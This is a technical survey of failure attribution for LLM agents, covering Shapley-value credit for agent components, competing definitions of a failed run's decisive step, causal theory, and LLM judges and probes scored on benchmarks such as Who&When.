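The shares also depend on what counts as a component. If an overpayment requires both a bad search and a missed date check, each gets 1/2. If the engineer then lists the search query and the search index as separate components, and both had to be faulty, each of the three components gets 1/3. The search's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the system hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect with a duplicated input to a model. Dividing the credit first between the search and the date check, and then within the search, would keep the search's share at 1/2, but the result would depend on how the engineer had grouped the components.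 *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes a similar criticism of a method that works through a neural network layer by layer.

### Every combination of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt:

- Planning told the agent to plan before each action.
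- Tool use let it search for text and look up keywords.
- Memory told it to keep track of what it had found.
- Structured reasoning set out a format for its thinking.
- Reflection told it to evaluate its own work after each step.

The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and answered 100 questions from HotpotQA in up to four steps each. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

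The agent did best with tools alone, scoring 0.233 over ten repetitions with different random seeds, compared with 0.177 with all five components. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The table gives the Shapley values on HotpotQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The middle column, calculated from Liu's scores, shows how much each component added when the other four were already present.

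| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Added to the other four, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.068 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | 0.000 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.044 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.003 | −0.057 |

The Shapley value for tools, +0.177, equals the full system's average score by coincidence. The Shapley values come from a single run through the 32 combinations, in which the full system scored 0.210 and the model with no components scored 0.047. The values for HotpotQA add up to the difference between those two scores, apart from rounding.

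Planning has the lowest Shapley value on HotpotQA, but removing it from the full system made almost no difference. Kumar and colleagues explain that this can happen because the effect of changing one thing in the actual system is only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of removing planning from the current agent therefore needs the middle column, but these measurements weren't precise enough for that. Memory appears to lower the full system's score by 0.044, but over ten seeds the system scored 0.170 without memory and 0.177 with it.

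The results also changed with the task and the model. On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for the full system and 22% for tools alone. An engineer who started with tools could reach this combination by adding reflection, which raises the score to 33% in Liu's table, and then structured reasoning. This contradicts Liu's claim that adding one component at a time to tools would never find the combination, because every first addition lowers the score.

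On HotpotQA, adding reflection to a system with tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the larger Llama 3.1 70B's score by the same amount. The 70B model scored 0.441 with its best combination of components and 0.372 with all of them, but Liu ran that test only once and the difference isn't statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with one to five components.

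Liu stresses that in every setting, some smaller combination matched or beat the full system. This is weak evidence of interference, because the full system was often compared with 31 others whose scores were noisy, and one of them would probably score higher by chance. The ten repetitions on the small model are much better evidence. In those, tools alone still beat the full system when Liu excluded the seed that had first suggested the result.

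The Llama models date from 2024, and newer models may need different components or fewer of them. All four components helped the more recent Claude models in *YouRA*, so adding components doesn't generally make agents worse. *MagTrace* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about magnetic materials by searching the scientific literature. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the agent clearly beat the same model answering without the literature. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage was no longer statistically clear. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the choice of model accounted for about three times as much variation in scores as the choice of harness. Teams should therefore measure their components again when they upgrade the model.

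### How a simple formula can fit and still mislead

Liu also fitted an additive formula to the 32 scores from HotpotQA,

f(S) = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it isn't. Each component has a fixed effect wᵢ, whatever else the agent has. The formula explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores, and Liu concludes that engineers can assess each component independently.

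But in the same paper, some components' effects change sign depending on which other components are present. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Liu says that for this reason a single ranking of components can't be reliable.

Both findings can hold because most of the variation comes from one component. The 16 combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and the 16 without them averaged 0.043. This difference alone explains about 86% of the variation, as calculated from Liu's scores. Among the 16 combinations with tools, the fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% that four effects fitted to 16 random numbers would explain on average. The formula is therefore good evidence that the agent needs tools, but it is little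 help to an engineer deciding what to add next.

The changes of sign are uncertain too. Liu compared 325 pairs of situations, and none of the 20 largest departures from the expected pattern was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The combination that produced the gain of 0.094 scored 0.254 in the single run but averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds, so much of the gain may have been luck. When Liu reworded the prompts, the rankings of six combinations correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions.

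The averages over ten seeds are firmer evidence of an interaction. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, but adding it to tools and structured reasoning barely changed the score, from 0.215 to 0.220. The difference between these two effects is about twice its standard error, if we treat the results as independent. Reflection probably does less harm when structured reasoning is present, but these averages don't show that it helps.

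### What takes the place of a missing component

In Liu's experiment, the block of text about tools also told the agent how to submit its final answer. Removing the block took away both the search function and those instructions, so the +0.177 combines the effects of losing both, as Liu acknowledges. Every measure of a component's contribution depends on what, if anything, replaces the component when it is removed.

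Suppose the agent correctly requests a $40 refund, but a faulty refund tool pays the customer $80. The tool's effect on the payment depends on what the tool is compared with.

| In place of the faulty tool | Customer receives | Tool's effect |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | $0 | $80 |
| A working tool | $40 | $40 |
| An older version with the same fault | $80 | $0 |

All three effects are correct. The manager who asks "Why $80 instead of $40?" needs the comparison with a working tool, while someone who asks why any money left the account needs the comparison with no tool. Kumar and colleagues similarly point out that a Shapley explanation explains why a model produced one output instead of a reference output, so the choice of reference determines which question is being answered.

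CapaBench, introduced in *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025), divides an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each run by a language model. To treat a module as absent, CapaBench runs it with Llama 3 8B instead of the model under test. CapaBench then measures the success rate for all 16 ways of assigning the two models to the four modules. On operating-system tasks, success rose from 1% with Llama in every module to 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning received 0.458 of that increase and planning received 0.078. These figures measure where Claude improved on Llama, so an essential planning module could get zero credit if both models planned equally well.

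*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) removes tools completely. The agent runs with different subsets S of its tools, and v(S) is how similar its reply is to the one it gave with all of them. With eight tools, the method samples about 130 combinations instead of all 256. When an agent based on GPT-4o-mini had to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator received a score between 0.74 and 0.98 in repeated tests.

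The two methods also measure different outcomes. CapaBench measures success, while AgentSHAP measures similarity to the agent's actual reply, whether or not that reply was right. A calculator that returned a wrong number could get a high AgentSHAP score because it determined the reply. That score is useful for explaining what produced the reply, but it isn't evidence that the tool was useful.

Yang and colleagues checked how much their choice of replacement model mattered by using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama on a set of robot tasks. The Shapley values changed, but the ranking of the tested models was fairly stable for reasoning, where 92% of pairs stayed in the same order. For reflection, only 58% did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

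No replacement for a removed component suits every purpose. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls the choice of reference values an open problem for Shapley methods that explain neural networks, and agents add further complications. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers tested all eight combinations of three tools for translating mathematics into a formal language. For the combination with no tools, they used a single ordinary model call, reasoning that an agent loop without tools is equivalent. If the two differ, the tools also get credit for the effect of the loop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an agent that receives a lesson from an earlier attempt may improve because of the lesson, or because the text happens to contain useful details from that attempt. Comparing it with an agent that has no memory can't separate these explanations,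 but comparing it with one that receives the raw record of the attempt would help.

### From an average to one run

Liu examined 19 HotpotQA questions that the small model answered reasonably well with tools alone but badly with all five components. Planning was harmful in 84% of these cases, memory and reflection in 68% each, and structured reasoning in 58%. Reflection was harmful this often even though its average contribution was slightly positive. In 13 of the 19 cases, at least one of these four components was harmful and at least one was not. Blaming planning every time because it had the worst average would have been wrong in about three cases.

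The shop has the same problem. Even if the search index causes most of a year's overpayments, a network timeout may have caused last Tuesday's. A rare cause can have a tiny average effect and still be the whole cause of one failure.

Shapley values can describe a single run if v(S) describes that run, as in the example of the unchecked policy. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses them to divide the effect of infrastructure faults among individual messages. But the investigator must restore the run and find out what would have happened if different parts of it had been changed, which is much harder than testing an agent on a new set of tasks.

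Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent's credit for success can differ from its responsibility for failure. Some agents contributed little to the content of a good answer but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the result when the researchers corrupted their output. A low share of the credit therefore doesn't justify leaving a component unmonitored.

### Fair shares can still be wrong

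The axioms govern how to divide a total once someone has chosen the components, the score and the replacement for whatever is missing, but they don't limit those choices. If Liu's table of scores mixes the effect of searching with that of knowing how to submit an answer, the Shapley values will mix them too, even though they satisfy the axioms.

Even with good choices, the result can be misleading. Suppose memory adds 20 percentage points to the refund agent's success rate when the agent has no search, and subtracts 20 when it has search. The Shapley value of memory is zero, although removing it would change the success rate in both cases. The dummy axiom gives zero to any component that never matters, but other components can also score zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for inputs that are relevant to a prediction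 and nonzero for irrelevant ones.

The additivity axiom is also less obviously fair than the others. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". Without it, other ways of dividing the total would satisfy the remaining axioms. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should add up when inputs interact. For the overpayment that needed two mistakes, "both steps were necessary" is a complete and accurate account. The shares of 0.455 are useful for comparing such failures with others, but they don't measure separate harm done by each step.

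Before calling a set of shares faithful, researchers need to check it against interventions that weren't used to calculate it. Horovicz's test of AgentSHAP doesn't do this. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the reply's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring tool reduced it by 0.05. But AgentSHAP already uses the effect of removing each tool by itself to calculate the scores, so the agreement is unsurprising.

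In a more demanding test, Yang and colleagues used the Shapley values to choose the best model for each module in each of seven kinds of task, then measured how well the combined agent performed. It beat the best single model on four kinds of task and tied on two. On mathematics, it scored 83.8%, while Qwen 2.5 32B running all four modules scored 86.6%. The values were therefore useful for building better agents, but they came from testing each model's modules alongside Llama's, so they couldn't fully predict how the modules would work with one another.

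## Does a failed run have one decisive step?

An engineer can use a component's share of the blame to decide what to work on, but someone debugging a single failed run usually wants to know where it went wrong. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step responsible, or the agent that took it. Researchers often call that step "decisive", but they define "decisive" in at least four ways.

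- Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced a similar benchmark, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails.
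- Shah chooses the last step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the outcome.
- Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, accept any step where a single replacement action rescues the run.

### One run, four answers

Suppose the shop's agent handles the headphones in six steps. It starts with a 90% chance of paying the correct $40. The table shows its chance of success after each step, and what that chance would have been if someone had replaced the step with a better action and let the agent continue.

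| Step | What the agent did | Chance of success afterwards | Chance after a better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the returns policy without asking for the current version | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Opened last year's policy without checking the date | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | Looked up the order | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | Drafted a refund of $80 | 2% | 80% |
| 5 | Sent the request, and the tool paid $80 at once | 0% | 100% |
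| 6 | Told the customer that the matter was settled | 0% | 0% |

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive step would be step 1. The definition assumes that when a mistake is corrected, the later actions are made correct too. Correcting the first mistake then always leads to success, unless the task was impossible from the start, so the decisive step is the first mistake. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

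Step 5 is the decisive step under TraceElephant's definition. After drafting an $80 refund, the agent still has a small chance of correcting itself, but after the payment it has none. Chen and colleagues also consider roles. If the shop had a second agent that reviewed drafts and triggered the payment by approving them, they would hold the reviewer responsible for missing the error.

Shah's answer depends on the number of reruns. To test a step, Shah repeatedly restores the run to the moment before it and lets the same agent choose again and continue. After step 3, the agent had a 25% chance of success, so about five of 20 reruns of step 4 would succeed. After step 4, it had a 2% chance, so there is a 67% chance that all 20 reruns of step 5 would fail. With 20 reruns per step, step 4 is therefore probably the last step with a detectable effect. With 400, about eight reruns of step 5 would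 succeed, and the answer would change to step 5.

With unlimited reruns, this method and TraceElephant's definition would always give the same answer if a "feasible" continuation means one the agent has some chance of producing. The last step worth redoing is then the one that reduces the chance of success to zero.

Shah has good reason to choose the last such step, because redoing an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later one. If the agent redid step 3, it would succeed 25% of the time, even though that step, looking up the order, was no mistake. A step can therefore have a large effect without being at fault.

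Canale and Soulis would accept any of steps 1 to 5 as decisive. For each step, they measure how often the agent succeeds after its action is replaced and subtract how often it succeeds after repeating its own action. The gains for the five steps are 30, 70, 70, 78 and 100 percentage points. Step 3 counts because opening the current policy then would have rescued the run.

The subtraction matters because an agent can succeed on a second attempt by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success. Suppose someone tries five useless replacements for step 3, and each leaves the agent with its 25% chance of success. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the five runs will succeed, which would make step 3 look responsible.

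The chance of success falls most at step 2, from 60% to 25%, but none of the three definitions that pick a single step would pick that one.

Real runs can also have more than one decisive step. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its 44-step run failed because of a missing or incomplete email. They asked 13 models to repair the run by changing one action. Nine rewrote the email at step 43. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its own email. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none. Five continuations give only rough estimates, but two repairs nine steps apart appear to have worked. Across all 62 failures in the benchmark, pairs of models chose the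 same step 62% of the time.

### Three tests from the theory of causation

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about which events caused an outcome, and their tests give some reason to prefer one definition to another.

The simplest is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015) states this formally in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, where an event passes the test if some alternative to it would have prevented the outcome. In the refund run, each of steps 1 to 5 probably passes. The test gives no reason to prefer the earliest or the latest, so it supports Canale and Soulis's definition most directly. The steps that Shah and TraceElephant select can also pass, because the agent still had a way to succeed just before them, but earlier steps pass too.

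Who&When's definition changes too much to be a but-for test, because it corrects the later steps as well as the mistake. If the agent does everything right after step 1, it will notice the date on the old policy, open the current one and pay $40, however badly it searched. The corrected run would therefore succeed even with the first mistake left in place, so its success doesn't show that that mistake made a difference.

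The but-for test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation solves this by holding some other facts fixed. In the 2015 version, the investigator can hold them only at the values they actually had. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and there is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that

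[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

In words, if X had taken some other value x′ while W stayed as it was, the outcome would not have happened. A further condition excludes anything unnecessary from the cause. In the example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle.

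The shop's agent could also have a backup cause. Suppose it reads the old policy, stops looking and never opens the note in memory that promises a full refund. If an investigator replaces the old policy with the current one, the agent keeps looking, finds the note and still pays $80, so the old policy fails the but-for test. But if the investigator also keeps the note unopened, as it was in the original run, the agent pays $40. The old policy was therefore a cause of the $80 refund, and the unread note was not.

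More things count as causes under this account than under Canale and Soulis's definition, which allows only one replacement and would exclude the policy here. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the account.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the account from a yes-or-no answer to a degree of responsibility,

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1, because changing any of them reverses the result. After an 11–0 win, five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

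This number distinguishes two cases that get the same Shapley values. Each of two mistakes has a degree of 1 if the overpayment needed both, and 1/2 if either would have been enough. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total, so they are less useful for dividing a loss.

If each correction in the six-step run would have worked by itself, every corrected step has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the degrees don't show which step is decisive. They are more useful when no single correction works. Canale and Soulis's 62 failures included five that none of the 13 models could repair, and the researchers suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. If three mistakes are each enough to ruin a run, it has no decisive step under their definition, but each mistake has a degree of 1/3.

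All these answers also depend on how an investigator divides the run into steps. Halpern and Pearl say that causal claims are always relative to a model, including the choice of which events to represent. Benchmarks make this choice differently. Magentic-One, a team of agents, makes about 29 model calls per run in both Who&When and TraceElephant, but Who&When counts some of the team's internal deliberation as separate steps, and its logs can reach almost 80 steps.

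### Experts who read the same run

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* tested how far experts agree. It introduced MP-Bench, which contains 289 failed runs from 121 configurations of agents. Three experts, with between five and more than ten years of relevant experience, independently read every run and could mark as many steps as they liked. For each marked step, they explained the failure and wrote what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

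Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

The figures overstate the experts' disagreement because a step that three experts marked counts only once. Counted individually, about 65% of marks were on steps that at least one other expert also marked. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how readily each expert marked minor errors. An expert who marks ten steps and one who marks only the worst two could agree completely about what made the run fail.

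Experts can disagree about facts or about what the agent should have done, and these disagreements need different remedies. In the refund run, two experts might disagree about whether the search results included the current policy, which they can settle by checking the log. They might also disagree about whether the agent would have paid $40 after reading that policy, and reruns can provide evidence about this.

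They might instead agree on all this but disagree about step 1. One thinks a careful agent should always ask for the current policy, while the other thinks it may assume that the shop's own search returns the current one. A rerun can't settle this, because the shop has to decide what it expects of the agent. The main example in *Rethinking Failure Attribution* is the same kind of disagreement. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first and marks a step that skips this as a failure, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

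Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death, but deserves little blame if they couldn't have known about the side effect. Similarly, an agent that opens an outdated policy labelled "current" causes the overpayment, but an expert may reasonably refuse to call that step a mistake.

MP-Bench doesn't separate disagreements about standards from disagreements about facts, although its annotations might make this possible. Experts who propose different ideal actions probably disagree about standards, while those who propose the same action but describe different events probably disagree about facts, or one of them has misread the log. However, a language model merges the experts' explanations of each step into one text for scoring, which can hide the difference.

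The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and its recommendation is to fix the highest-ranked steps first. This is sensible when an engineer has no other evidence, but agreement alone doesn't show that correcting a step would make the run succeed.

A shared definition probably removes some disagreement. TraceElephant's annotators all looked for the point where failure became inevitable. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement on the step was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Who&When's annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Both benchmarks publish a single agreed step for each run, so users can't see which labels were difficult.

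### When the agent leaves something undone

Even under a precise definition, a failed run may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for the action that made success impossible in 596 failed runs from their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. They checked at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the right database records. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most runs, success remained possible throughout because the agent had stopped too early without doing any lasting damage.

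Naagarajan and Streif call these failures omissions. In one, an airline agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the conversation to a human without changing the reservation. The run raised no error and ended politely. For omissions, the benchmark labels the step where the agent gave up, but the researchers say this is a convention and that such failures have no decisive step.

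The 11.1% figure comes from 596 failures, all by the small Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't describe agents in general. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 36.4% of that model's airline failures but only 2.3% of its retail failures. For GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks, the share was 87.4%.

The figure also depends on how a decisive step is defined. If changing the reservation required only one action, replacing the transfer with that action would have made the run succeed. The transfer would then count as a decisive step under Canale and Soulis's definition, although Naagarajan and Streif find none.

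But the agent could have made the change at other points besides the transfer, which is why omissions are hard to assign to a step. In 17 of the failures that Canale and Soulis studied, the agent never opened an attached image that it needed to read, though it could have done so at many points. An engineer can often repair an omission without deciding exactly when it happened. Of the 792 valid repairs that the 13 models proposed, 419 made the agent read something it had skipped. These raised the success rate by 41 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the 47 for repairs that corrected a faulty action.

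An agent leaves many things undone in every run, and most of them don't matter, so an explanation of a failure needs a way to choose which omissions to name. Philosophers have the same problem with a plant that dies in hot weather because nobody watered it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes four positions on whether omissions are causes. They may never be causes, they may be causes like any other event, they may be causes of a secondary kind, or their status may depend on what someone ought to have done. The paper traces the dispute to different views of what is normal. If doing nothing always counts as more normal than acting, no omission can be a cause. Halpern (2014) also notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that ideas of what is normal affect what people call a cause.

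The position based on what someone ought to have done is the most useful for agents. It lets us blame the gardener for not watering the plants without also blaming every neighbour who didn't water them. An explanation of an omission should name the missing action, the rule or request that called for it, and the last point at which it would have worked. For the airline agent, the explanation might be: "The agent never changed the reservation, although the customer had asked it to and the policy allowed it. It lost its last chance to do so when it transferred the conversation."

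An engineer can test this explanation by inserting the missing action and letting the run continue. If the run then succeeds, that would confirm that the omission mattered, but it wouldn't explain why the agent stopped. Perhaps the agent was following an instruction in the prompt to transfer customers whenever it is unsure, which the engineer could test by changing that instruction. If the airline's policy required a transfer, the agent did the right thing and the benchmark's expected outcome is wrong.

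### Several explanations and one repair

Accepting several decisive steps in a run makes it harder for engineers to know where to start on a repair, especially when they have hundreds of failures. Some methods therefore always choose one step. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to assess which errors, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If several qualify, the model picks one by comparing how directly each explains the failure and how strong the evidence is. In one example, it found a chain of errors at steps 12, 16 and 19 and chose step 16, as the benchmark's annotators had.

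Needing one repair doesn't mean the failure had one cause. The best place to make the repair depends on facts outside the run. If the shop makes its search return only current policies, it will prevent similar mistakes in every task that uses those policies. Checking amounts just before payment will also catch overpayments that have other causes. Two engineers can agree about why the customer received $80 and still choose different repairs, because one has access to the search index and the other maintains the payment tool.

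A failed run can have several acceptable explanations, but some explanations are still wrong. In the late-delivery example, one model attributed the failure to a refund at step 42 and changed the refund amount. All five continuations then failed, although three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original action. The diagnosis was therefore wrong under any definition based on what happens after a change.

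It therefore makes sense to find out which changes would have rescued the run before choosing one to make. For the headphones run, an investigator could list the effect of replacing each of steps 1 to 5, then recommend fixing the search because the same mistake could affect other customers. The label "step 4" alone is much harder to check, because another investigator could correctly answer "step 1" or "step 5" under a different definition.

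## Can a language model find the cause by reading the transcript?

Engineers can give the transcript of a failed run to a second language model and ask where the run went wrong. This takes a few model calls, works on old logs and needs no access to the running system. For the headphones refund, the second model would read about the search, the old policy, the draft and the payment, then reply with a step number. Researchers call the second model a judge and usually test it by counting how often it names the step that human annotators chose.

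### Scores on Who&When

Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. A single program, CaptainAgent, assembled 126 of those systems, creating a new team of agents for each task. The other system, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the failures. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), all the systems ran on GPT-4o, so the benchmark records the mistakes of a model from 2024. CaptainAgent's runs average about nine steps, and Magentic-One's are several times longer.

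Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The agent is easier to name because a team has only a few agents, and each takes many steps. In the shop, which has only one agent, a judge could get a perfect score for naming the agent without any information about the failure.

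Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores:

| Judge | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs | Right agent, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38% | 35.71% | 67.86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.79% | 25.00% | 57.14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.79% | 35.71% | 82.14% |
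| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.03% | 39.29% | 78.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.86% | 28.57% | 67.86% |

Reporting these scores to two decimal places overstates their precision. The scores are all multiples of 1/63 for the shorter runs and 1/28 for the longer ones, so the researchers evidently tested the judges on 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones. The best scores are then 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28, with 95% confidence intervals of about 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%. On the longer runs, the best of these judges got only four more answers right than the worst.

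*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on nearly the whole benchmark. The highest scores from simple prompting were about 32% on the shorter runs and 21% on the longer ones. These are lower than most of the scores in the table, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the choice of runs.

More capable models are clearly better at this task, although they still miss the labelled step about half the time or more. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the five large models scored at least 43% on the shorter runs and 25% on the longer ones, while the seven small models never exceeded 22% and 11%. They still conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because accuracy didn't rise steadily with size among the small models.

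### How much a judge can score by position alone

A method can score well without using the content of a run if the labelled steps tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif measured this with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of failures, in which Llama agents mostly gave up too early, naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the judges or other methods they tested on those sets did as well.

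This is mostly because their benchmark labels an omission at the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. For the 38 failures in which replay confirmed a decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. (Random guessing does well here because the runs are short.)

Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a method's gain over the best positional rule,

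L = Acc(f) − A_pos,

where Acc(f) is the share of runs in which method f names the labelled step, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best positional rule. They choose the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that it gets no unfair advantage from being the best of several.

Suppose one judge picks the labelled step in 75 of 100 failed refund runs, but the label is on the last step in 70 of them. The judge's gain over always picking the last step is 5 percentage points. A second judge is right in only 40 of 100 runs from another shop, but the best positional rule is right in 10, so its gain is 30 points. This is much better evidence that the second judge used what happened in the runs.

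A judge can understand the runs and still have a negative gain if it defines the decisive step differently. On the airline failures where naming the last step was right 88% of the time, a judge based on a Mistral model scored 41%. Its score rose to 85% when the researchers explained that the give-up point counts as decisive, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition.

Positional rules are weaker on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the shorter runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the longer ones. Naagarajan and Streif compared these rules with the published results of several methods. RAFFLES has one model propose a faulty step and others check its reasoning. CORRECT gives the judge descriptions of known kinds of error, and CHIEF builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another. AgenTracer trains a small model on failures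 created by replaying runs and injecting faults.

| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Gain, in points | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Shorter | 51.6% | +35.7 | +25 to +46 |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer to the task | Shorter | 42.9% | +27.0 | +16 to +37 |
| CORRECT | Shorter | 38.1% | +22.2 | +12 to +33 |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Shorter | 37.3% | +21.4 | +11 to +32 |
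| Best original Who&When method | Shorter | 25.4% | +9.5 | −1 to +19 |
| CHIEF | Longer | 29.3% | +17.2 | +2 to +31 |
| RAFFLES | Longer | 27.6% | +15.5 | +2 to +29 |
| AgenTracer | Longer | 20.7% | +8.6 | −5 to +21 |
| CORRECT | Longer | 17.2% | +5.1 | −7 to +17 |
| Best original Who&When method | Longer | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to +7 |

Six of the ten results are reliably better than the positional rule. The original methods look even worse when compared with other simple rules, because always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the shorter runs. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above that.

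The best current judges also beat the fixed rules. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 52.38%, 26 points higher than the second-step rule. On the longer runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 39.29%, about 26 points higher than the best fixed choice, the ninth step, which scores 13.4%. The rules were scored on the whole benchmark and the judges on part of it, but even the lower ends of the judges' confidence intervals are above the rules' scores. Language models can therefore find relevant evidence in a transcript.

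Beating positional rules doesn't show that a judge is using evidence about the cause. A judge that had learned which mistakes annotators find most striking would also beat every such rule. Scoring a judge by whether its proposed repair works avoids this problem, and always choosing the last step fails under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to repair the final step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

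### Does the model already know the answer?

Zheng and colleagues argue that small models' internal activity contains more information about a failure than their answers do. They ran the transcripts through seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe on this activity to separate the labelled steps from the others. For a new transcript, they select the step with the highest probe score.

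The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models. It also includes grafting, a method the researchers built on the same idea.

| | Best of three prompts | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter runs | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Longer runs | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs. Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

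But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled failures while the prompted model saw none. About a quarter of the labels in the shorter runs are on the second step, and a model's internal activity normally carries information about position. The probe could learn from the annotators' habits to favour early steps, or steps by a certain kind of agent, without detecting any mistake. The Mistral judge's jump from 41% to 85% shows how much a score can depend on knowing the labelling convention.

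Position alone can't account for a score of 48%, because the best fixed choice is right only 26% of the time. But the probe might combine position with the agent's role, the length of the step or its wording. The researchers don't report training a second probe on only those surface features. If it scored nearly as well, there would be little reason to think that the first had found knowledge of the cause.

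The results on the longer runs have another weakness. The researchers trained a separate probe at two points in every layer, which makes 56 probes for the largest Qwen model, and don't explain how they chose the one to report. If they chose it by its score on the test runs, luck could account for much of the result. The best of 56 independent methods, each right 13.4% of the time, would typically get eight of the 28 longer runs right, the same as the Qwen probe. Neighbouring layers are similar, so luck would have a smaller effect here than with independent methods. It couldn't explain the 30 correct answers out of 63 on the shorter runs.

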